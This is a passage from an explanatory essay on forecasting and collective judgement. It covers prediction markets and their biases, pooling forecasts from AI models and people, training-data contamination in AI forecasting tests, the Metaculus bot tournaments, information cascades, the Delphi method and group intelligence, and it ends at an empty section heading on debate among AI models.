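Calculating the terms starts with grouping forecasts with the same probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

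Both rain forecasters had a miscalibration of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The one who always said 0.5 had a resolution of 0. The one who said 0.9 or 0.1 had a resolution of 0.4² = 0.16, which is the whole difference between their scores of 0.25 and 0.09.

The *PNAS* result therefore makes it reasonable to read a typical price as a probability, but only a comparison on the same events can show whether another forecast would have been better. In Decker's comparisons, the markets consistently beat every rival forecast except sports betting odds, which come from other markets. The published abstract is more restrained than the study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, which went further than calibration can support by suggesting that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed".

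### Thin markets and long shots

Israelinfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* (2026) reports that before voting began in the Israeli election of 27 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Gadi Eizenkot a 56 per cent chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5 per cent, but the odds reversed after the first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead. One surprise of this size is only weak evidence that the market was inaccurate, because events with a 27.5 per cent chance should happen more than a quarter of the time.

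The disagreement between exchanges is harder to excuse. *Israel Election Odds Split on Vote Day* (Petrov, 2026) reports that on voting day Eizenkot's chance was 44 per cent on Kalshi and 55 per cent on Polymarket. If the contracts had the same terms, anyone could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 44 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 45, and collected $1 whatever happened. Fees, limits on who may use each exchange and the wait for payment can discourage people from closing such gaps. This gap existed even though the market had attracted more than $70 million.

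Smaller markets have worse problems because, with few traders, a price can stay out of date for weeks, and one person's mistake or deliberate manipulation can set it. Only 39 people traded in a market on the results of a US defence agency's social science programme, and neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. A subsidy keeps a price available but may not pay for much research, since nobody will spend a week studying a question for a share of $69. Most money goes to questions that people enjoy betting on. According to Asterisk, in risk monitoring these are also questions that readers need answered. It counts 2,821 such markets, with $3.8 billion in trades.

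Prices also tend to be too high for unlikely events. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1, but pays out only 3 per cent of the time. Its buyers lose 40 per cent of their money on average, but anyone who bets against them must put up 95 cents to gain an average of 2. Fees can easily wipe out this profit, and the error then persists. This matters most for rare disasters. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19 per cent chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. That figure later fell to 5 per cent, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), which reports that researchers doubt the value of markets on disease outbreaks.

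### Distant dates

A bet on a distant event ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4 per cent a year, 50 cents grows to 74 cents in ten years. Paying 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens within ten years therefore makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 74 per cent, and betting against it at the same price only for someone who puts it below 26 per cent. Anyone in between has no reason to trade, so the price could remain at 50 cents even if all well-informed people thought the chance was 70 per cent. An exchange can largely solve this by paying interest on deposits. But interest doesn't help with bets on human extinction, because the winners would not be alive to collect, so markets can't replace the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's surveys on that question.

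### Conditional markets

Hanson has proposed using markets to choose between policies. For example, traders could bet on a company's profits in two markets, one that applies only if the board dismisses the chief executive and one that applies only if it does not. The board would choose the option with the higher forecast profits, and all bets in the other market would be refunded.

The difficulty is that a decision can be a sign of trouble as well as a cause of change. Suppose four companies in five are sound and the rest have hidden losses. Boards dismiss the chief executive at 10 per cent of sound companies and 80 per cent of troubled ones. A dismissal always helps, raising the chance of meeting the profit target by ten percentage points:

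| | Chance of meeting the target if dismissed | Chance if kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound company | 80% | 70% |
| Troubled company | 30% | 20% |
| Correct market price, when traders cannot tell which kind it is | 47% | 67% |

The prices in the last row are accurate forecasts, because two-thirds of the companies that dismiss their chief executive are troubled. A board that took the prices as advice would keep its chief executive and be worse off. More traders or larger subsidies would not help, since the prices already correctly forecast how companies that keep or dismiss their chief executive will fare, while the board needs to know the effect of the dismissal itself.

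The company could fix the problem by making some decisions at random and refunding all bets on the others. The prices would then be 70 per cent for dismissal and 60 per cent for keeping the chief executive, which is the right comparison. But the company would have to be willing to decide at random whether to dismiss its chief executive.

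## Pooling forecasts from AI models, and from people together with AI

A researcher can put the same question to a dozen AI models in a minute, while a panel of human experts takes weeks to assemble. But AI models learn from much the same text, so they may make much the same mistakes, and adding more models does not correct the mistakes they share.

In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, an early test of pooling AI forecasts, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament and took the median. The median forecast had a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of 925 human forecasters, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The models leaned towards "yes", although only about half the events happened.

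Thirty-one questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally good. If the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.036. The test would then probably have missed a long-run difference of 0.05 between the crowds. The human forecasters were also volunteers, not superforecasters.

### When the training data contain the answer

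Schoenegger and colleagues asked about events that had not yet happened. Many other tests use past events because the answers are already available. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If an election took place before that date, the model may have learned the result from news reports, so its forecast could be partly memory, a problem called contamination.

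Suppose a model has memorised the outcomes of half the questions in a test and assigns those outcomes a probability of 0.95. It has no information about the rest and assigns them 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.126, about as good as the superforecasters' score in the first week of a question, though it has no forecasting ability.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through a model's training data from leaks through information the model receives during the test. For example, a model asked to forecast as if it were March may search the web and find an article from May. Choosing questions that resolve after the training cutoff prevents the first kind of leak but not the second. Asking about events that are still in the future prevents both.

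Douven measured how much contamination matters, using 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the internet. GPT-5.2's forecast was on the right side of 0.5 for 78 per cent of the questions that resolved before the model's training cutoff and 51 per cent of those that resolved later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 70 and 44 per cent.

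These memories also changed which models looked best. On all 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36 per cent worse than that of ten large commercial ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was only 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from fourteenth to sixth. A contaminated test can therefore make the wrong model look best, and a rule that weights models by past accuracy may favour models with recent training cutoffs instead of skilled ones.

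### What learned weights added

Douven's main comparison used only the 94 uncontaminated questions. It included two rules, a regression and a small neural network, that had been trained on 160 older questions to combine the 15 models' forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Always saying 0.5 | 0.250 |

Both learned rules beat every individual model, including the one that turned out to be best. But this was an easy test, because every model did worse than always forecasting 0.5 (the last row, which Douven's comparison does not include). Every rule except the regression also did worse than that.

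A rule can improve on overconfident forecasts simply by moving them towards 0.5. One test of whether the learned rules did more than this is how often they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. The mean did so 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 63 per cent for the regression and 66 per cent for the neural network. The learned rules therefore extracted some real information from the forecasts that was lost in the plain average.

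Douven argues that it came from differences between the models' errors. The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and these were not the most accurate models. The correlation for this tendency was 0.48, which could still be chance with only 15 models. A formula that used just two models, and moved away from 0.5 only when they disagreed, scored 0.243. This score slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because Douven derived the formula from a network whose training data included about half of the 94 questions.

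The human market did much better. Douven compared each model with the market's price at the model's training cutoff, so that later news would not give the traders an advantage. On the original 208 questions, the models' Brier scores were on average 1.95 times the market's. The date matching was imperfect, because three-quarters of the questions had already resolved by the latest cutoffs, and for those the comparison used the market's closing price. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff came before most of the questions resolved. It scored 0.338 and the market 0.204. The market was only moderately better than a constant forecast of 0.5, and the model was much worse.

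Douven attributes the difference from the 2024 result to the human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues' volunteers were, like the models, generalists with little at stake. Manifold's traders chose questions they knew about, watched one another's bets and kept updating their own.

### Weaker members with different errors

Peng and colleagues found a stronger result for AI crowds using ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events from markets, forecasting websites and public data, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 of its AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether any pair of weaker models in each group, with weights learned from other questions, could match the group's most accurate model. At least one pair did in 11 of the 16 groups.

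The figure of 11 involves hindsight, because the researchers counted the best pair in each group, out of about 70 on average. With learned weights, 28 per cent of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with only 6 per cent with a plain average. A more useful figure for someone who can use only weaker models is that 96 per cent of pairs with learned weights did at least as well as both of their members, compared with 66 per cent with plain averages. The test may have been somewhat easy, because Peng and colleagues randomly split related parts of the same question between the training and test data.

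Larger groups of weaker models hardly helped. With three members, the number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12, and with four or five it was 11 again. The formula for the effective number of independent members predicts this when errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, two members count as 1.11 independent ones and five as 1.19.

Aitchison and colleagues (2026), whose study Peng and colleagues summarise, considered which models to choose when there is money for only a fixed number of forecasts. They found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so adding a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes may improve the pooled forecast more than adding another leading one. Suppose, for example, that the best model has a typical error of 1 and that either of two other models could join it.

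| Candidate | Its typical error | Correlation with the best model's errors | Error of a plain average | Error with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A weaker, different model | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The second candidate is much less accurate on its own but improves the pooled forecast much more. Neither changes the result greatly, which is usually the case when pooling AI models.

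Choosing members only for being different doesn't work. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 25 models into three clusters by how they reasoned about 350 unrelated problems. It then tested several ways of forming a crowd on two sets of 100 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. On the yes-or-no questions in one set, a crowd of three, made up of the most typical model from each cluster, got 81 of 100 right. A vote of all 25 models got 80, and a single model chosen for its record on other questions from the set got 79.

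Differences of one question are too small to show which method is more accurate, but the three models did no worse than the 25 and cost about 80 per cent less to run. Some models are unusual because they are often wrong, and when the researchers instead picked the models that differed most within each cluster, the crowd did worse on the other set than about 95 per cent of randomly drawn crowds of the same size.

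### Pooling several forecasts from one model

Language models give varying answers to the same question, so forecasters can ask one model several times and average its answers. Metaculus, for example, runs bots that use a language model to research questions and submit forecasts, and each bot forecasts five times. Averaging reduces the random variation between answers but not the error the model makes every time. If that repeated error accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, averaging five answers reduces the typical error by 8 per cent, and averaging a million would reduce it by 11 per cent.

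In the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues described in 2025, several AI agents research a question separately, and a supervisor agent reconciles their forecasts. The system then applies a statistical correction for poor calibration.

Unlike an averaging rule, a supervisor can check the facts behind a disagreement and discard a mistaken forecast. Suppose one agent gives a bill a 0.8 chance of passing because it needs a simple majority, and another gives it 0.3 because it needs two-thirds. The average, 0.55, is a poor forecast whichever agent has the rule right, but a supervisor can look up the rule and keep only the forecast based on it. However, a supervisor's own mistake can override several correct forecasts, whereas each member of an average of ten has only a tenth of the weight.

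### Ten bots against ten professionals

The best evidence on current AI crowds comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus runs for bots. Metaculus reports that 173 bots forecast 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, answered 99 of the questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

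Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. This makes it a fair test, because the choice of members did not depend on the questions that decided the contest. On yes-or-no questions each team's forecast was its members' median. The score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. For example, if an event happens after the bots said 0.72 and the professionals 0.80, the score is −10.5.

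The table shows the average scores. The summer 2026 results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Tournament | Average score of the ten best bots | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
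| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

By summer the difference between the two teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could still have a modest real advantage. The professionals did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

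Pooling helped the bots only a little. In the spring, a team of the best two did better than the best one alone, but teams of up to ten did about as well as the team of two. The good bots may be too similar for adding more of them to help. Of the ten highest-placed bots whose makers replied to a Metaculus survey, nine used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, in their final forecasts. The maker of the bot in eleventh place had deliberately included Grok, a model from another company, because its errors were less correlated with the other models' errors.

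### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In the summer Wilson also pooled all 274 bots. This crowd scored −12.08 against the professionals, which means it typically gave the actual outcome 11 per cent less probability than they did. Teams of 30 or more bots all did worse than the team of ten.

Each member added to the crowd here ranked below those already in it, as in the fantasy football study, and a crowd does not get worse merely by getting larger. The entrants vary widely. In the spring, more than a third were Metaculus' own bots, which used the same short prompt with different language models. Metaculus runs these bots to compare models and search services, so they include old models, and at least one did no research.

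The median makes the problem worse. Suppose ten bots find a document that justifies a forecast of 0.85, and the other 264 miss it and forecast about 0.70. The median of the ten is 0.85, but the median of all 274 is 0.70, as if none of them had found the document. If the event happens, all 274 together score 19 points less than the ten.

Weak bots do more harm to a pooled forecast when their errors are correlated, and bots that run the same prompt and read the same news service are likely to miss the same document. Pooling their forecasts requires selecting among the bots or weighting them unequally, and the tournament's record provides the information for both.

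According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots each combined several forecasts, corrected the result for poor calibration and set upper and lower limits on it. They also used more research sources than the other bots, about 1.7 on average against 1.0. Extra sources add information that extra forecasts from the same information cannot.

### How close AI is to the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems were probably level with the superforecasters' median on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and any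 error in that adjustment affects the comparison.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a more serious objection, that AI systems may be copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here too, but the objection matters for pooling. If ten models all repeat the market price, their average is that price, so it adds nothing to pool them with each other or with the market.

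Results from open competitions are consistent with those from ForecastBench but are not conclusive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places and an AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, on 20 August, but compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, whose system came third in the spring, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

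By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered it settled that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The leading systems are mostly specialised systems that combine language models with research tools, and Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. The FutureEval results are stronger evidence that AI equals the best human forecasters than that it beats them.

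### Putting people and AI in the same group

Whether a mixed group outperforms its members depends heavily on who is better to begin with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the experiments show the pattern (figures are percentages correct):

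| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

In a typical experiment, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the decision. People who are good at the task can often tell when the AI is wrong, as with the birds, but people who are worse at it than the AI will often overrule the AI when it is right. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but this problem becomes more common as AI improves, because more people are then worse at the task than the AI.

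Forecasting experiments from the same period found that AI advice helped ordinary people. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and co-authors gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. People with an advanced assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts, even when the researchers had instructed the advanced assistant to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The exact percentages mean little, because there were only six questions and one outlier changed the results considerably. The experiment did not consistently support the worry that a shared assistant would weaken the crowd by making people's forecasts too alike.

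People can also advise models. In a second part of their 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the human crowd's median forecast and let them revise their own. The models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. With a fixed rule such as averaging, neither people nor models have to judge how much weight to give the other's forecasts.

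A fixed rule for combining human and AI forecasts does not help if one is much less accurate than the other. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI models and experienced managers and investors ranked 30 technology ventures by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the campaigns were still running. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final results, and the human rankings had correlations of at most 0.45. Combining the best model's ranking with the best human's gave a less accurate ranking than the model's alone.

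Such a drop can occur even when the person has something to contribute. For unbiased forecasts of a quantity, the next table shows how different a person's errors must be from the AI's before averaging their forecasts improves on the AI alone.

| Person's typical error, relative to the AI's | A plain average helps if the error correlation is below | A well-weighted average helps if it is below |
|---|---|---|
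| 1.25 times | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 times | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 times | Never, unless their errors tend to be opposite | 0.50 |

A person whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can still improve the forecast if given a small weight, but will almost always make it worse if given equal weight.

Pooling is more promising when both forecasters are strong. The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but Alur and colleagues found that combining its forecasts with those prices beat the prices alone. This is a demanding comparison because anyone could have identified the market beforehand as the more accurate of the two. The improvement also shows that the system was not simply copying the market.

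Metaculus' ten professionals and ten best bots should be even better suited to being combined, because the two teams are about equally accurate. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts would have a typical error 5 per cent smaller than either team's. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 13 per cent smaller.

### What human members still add

Adding people's forecasts to those of AI models may help less as AI improves. Peng and colleagues cite Jeddi and colleagues (2026), who found that more accurate AI models make forecasts that more closely follow those of human crowds. Combining two nearly identical forecasts improves accuracy little, even when both are good.

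People can still know things that an AI system cannot find. Some traders in a market have local or professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI that reads the market price benefits from that knowledge but does not replace the traders who supply it. De Neufville also notes that AI systems cannot open some web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make. Better software should fix the problem with web pages. Overconfidence and missed connections are common among people too, so adding a person to the pool helps with them only if that person makes different mistakes from the AI.

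De Neufville now thinks human judgement is less of an advantage than he once did. People acquire a sense of how things usually turn out, but they often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans.

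Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. For a routine question, several AI forecasts checked by one skilled person may be a better use of money than a human panel, even if the panel would be slightly more accurate.

The case for people is stronger on questions unlike those in the tournaments. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge, for example how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Democrats will either win or lose, so only the forecast for the actual result can be scored, and a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. De Neufville adds that a decision-maker needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, which a single probability does not show. AI systems can explain this quickly and in detail,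 but tournaments that score only the probabilities do not test whether the explanations are right.

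## What happens when members discuss before they answer

Discussion lets members share the evidence behind their conclusions, while pooling combines only the conclusions. Someone who has misread a question or missed a document can therefore correct the mistake before answering. However, people who have talked tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

A group's average can therefore get worse even when every member's estimate improves. Suppose ten unbiased people each have a typical error of 1, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. They are equivalent to 3.6 independent people, so their average has a typical error of 0.53. After a discussion, each person's typical error falls to 0.8, but the correlation rises to 0.6. They are now equivalent to only 1.6 independent people, and the typical error of their average rises to 0.64. With the correlation at 0.6, the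 average would improve only if the discussion cut each person's typical error by more than a third.

### Information cascades

People who see what others chose may have good reason to ignore their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called the result an information cascade. Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants. Restaurant A is better, but nobody knows this. Each diner has a private tip that is right two times in three, and can see where earlier diners went but not their tips.

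1. The first diner's tip favours B, so this diner goes to B.
2. The second diner's tip also favours B, so this diner goes to B too.
3. The third diner's tip favours A. But the earlier choices reveal two tips for B, which outweigh one for A, so the third diner also goes to B.
4. The fourth diner realises that the third would have gone to B whatever the tip, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth faces the same two tips for B and makes the same decision.

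Everyone after that goes to B, even if all the later tips favour A, though nobody has reasoned badly. The first two tips are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, and the third diner is in the same position as the first (assuming that diners follow their own tip when the evidence is balanced). One queue in five therefore settles on the worse restaurant, and a queue of any length is right at most 80 per cent of the time. A secret vote among five diners is right about as often (79 per cent), and one among 101 diners would almost never be wrong.

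In the 1990s Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this with students who guessed which of two urns a ball came from. Cascades formed in about 70 per cent of the rounds in which they were possible. A choice between two options doesn't show how strong the evidence for it was, whereas a trader in a market can reveal more by how far they push the price. The simplest protection against cascades is for members to write down their answers before they hear anyone else's.

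### Three experiments that seem to disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a very mild form of influence in which participants could not talk to each other. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

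When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and students became more confident.

"Undermine" is a strong word for this result, because the students individually became more accurate, as the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply. According to the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of guesses shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, the average member's error must have fallen. The crowd's advantage over its average member shrank only because the members improved. The more serious problem was confidence, because anyone consulting such a group afterwards would find 12 confident people who nearly agreed, and might not realize that their average guess was no better than before.

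Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that letting members see other people's estimates could make a group's average more accurate. They randomly assigned 1,360 people either to online groups of 40, whose members saw other people's estimates and could revise their own, or to control groups without contact. In decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average reliably became more accurate. In centralised groups, where everyone saw one central person's estimate, the average moved towards that estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

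The decentralised groups improved because people with accurate estimates revised their estimates less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 160, for a mean of 120. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, it stays at 120. But if the two more accurate people move only a tenth of the way and the third still moves halfway, the guesses become 93, 111 and 140, and the mean falls to about 115.

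In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions face to face, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterward, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses, although a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses. Discussion probably reduced the bias in people's answers but pushed different groups' answers further apart. Averaging several groups removed much of that scatter and kept the smaller bias, while the average of 1,400 first guesses had little scatter but all of the original bias.

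A second chance to answer does not explain the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent on the questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues also found that averaging one revised answer from each of several groups gave 26 per cent less error than averaging the same number of revised answers from complete groups, because people who had talked to one another shared mistakes.

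The main result is based on only four questions that groups discussed. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, calls the result compelling but notes that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and would like another team to repeat the study.

### What reconciles them

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They argue that the effect of influence depends on who has it and on how the first guesses are distributed. In their model, one member has extra influence, ω, between 0 and 1:

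group's estimate = ω × (influential member's guess) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first guesses)

If most members' guesses are on the same side of the mean as the truth, an influential member chosen at random will probably move the group's average toward the truth. The Zurich students guessed the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. Their median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644, so almost any member who dominated the group would have brought its average closer to the correct figure.

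The reverse can happen when people underestimate. The students in São Paulo who guessed the number of candies in a jar had a mean guess of 531, but the jar held 636. Such guesses usually include a few very high ones, so more than half tend to be below the mean. If that was true here, a dominant speaker would probably have pulled the group further from the truth.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to conversation. In open discussion, talkative or persuasive people can gain a lot of influence, so discussion may make a group's average much more or much less accurate. When people exchange only numbers, influence stays more even and the effect on accuracy is steadier. They propose that discussion should do better than exchanging numbers if more than half the members' estimates are on the same side of the mean as the true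 answer, and worse if fewer are.

Nobody knows in advance which side the truth is on. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups that often face similar questions can learn from past ones. Otherwise, spreading influence evenly is the safer choice. In *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) concludes that groups improve most reliably when communication is less centralised, though Almaatouq and colleagues find no support for preferring less centralised communication on every kind of question.

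This theory deals with how much weight each first guess receives, but people can also work out a new answer through discussion. Navajas and colleagues tried seven rules for combining the members' first guesses, and none was as accurate as the groups' agreed answers. In a follow-up experiment, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) examined that reasoning by recording conversations in online chatrooms. The team overlaps with the earlier one, so this is not the outside replication that Stafford wanted. Groups of four had up to five minutes for each question. This time even a single group's agreed answer had much less error than the average of its members' first guesses (0.72 against 1.18 on a standardised scale), perhaps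 because people had longer to talk.

Some groups swapped their guesses and settled on a number in between. Others broke the problem into parts, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres per storey. Groups that broke problems down more were somewhat more accurate. To test whether the method caused the improvement, the researchers told 30 groups to break problems into parts and another 30 to share and combine their guesses. Breaking problems into parts worked modestly better. If errors were normally distributed, an answer from a group using that method would be more accurate than one from a group combining guesses about 57 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, people who broke problems down in groups improved more than people who did so alone.

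### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange of evidence while limiting the influence of status and personality. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. A typical version works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every member the same question.
2. Members answer separately and give reasons.
3. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and may ask people with unusual answers to explain them.
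4. Members reconsider and answer again.
5. The coordinator repeats the process until the answers settle, often after two to four rounds, and takes the median.

In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. At first, the highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest. By the end, after the researchers had made some corrections, it was only about twice the lowest. The trial showed that the method could produce agreement, but nobody could check whether the answer was right.

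Later studies used questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than the average of members' independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Delphi did well against simple averaging, but many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, and these comparisons do not show whether it beats a group's best member. One exception to the pattern is a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, in which spoken discussion improved on independent estimates but written feedback did not.

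Anonymity does not stop people from following a mistaken majority. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi. Participants influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had admitted they were undecided.

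### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Some groups may be better at working together than others. Woolley and colleagues' 2010 study of the group factor c covered 699 people. In its first part, 40 groups of three did five kinds of task. The average correlation between a group's scores on different tasks was 0.28, and one common factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. The leading factor would account for at least 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated, so the 43 per cent is less impressive than it may seem.

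The factor also predicted how well groups played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. It was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher if they included more women and if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence and found little support for a general factor. They argued that the correlations between tasks were low and could arise if a few groups made little effort on any task. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three new studies with 312 people. They found that members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking and the number of women made no clear difference.

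A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl and colleagues supported the factor with much more data, covering 22 studies and 1,356 groups. It also found that how members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. Woolley and Malone, who proposed the factor, were among its authors, so an independent analysis would carry more weight. There is now fairly good evidence that some groups do better across a range of tasks, but it is less clear how much of their advantage comes from something other than having able members.

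### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the "World" team. They had a day to vote on each move, and the team played the move with the most votes. Four young players published recommendations, and people discussed the position on an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

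Every vote counted equally, but some members had far more influence than others. The most important was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American and one of the four advisers. On the tenth move she proposed an idea that led the game into unfamiliar positions, and the World then followed her recommendations until move 50. Other strong players, including Russian grandmasters, contributed analysis, as did amateurs with chess programs. Krush and a few collaborators sorted through it and published what held up.

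The people discussing the game therefore found and tested the moves, and most voters only had to decide whose advice to trust. This arrangement weakened later in the game. On move 51 the voters did not choose the move Krush recommended, and on move 58 her advice arrived late and they chose a move that lost quickly.

The World almost certainly played better than its typical member could have, and probably better than Krush would have alone. It still lost to Kasparov, the best individual player. One game is little evidence, and Kasparov later said that he had read the World's forum during the game, which gave him an unusual advantage.

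### Debate among AI models

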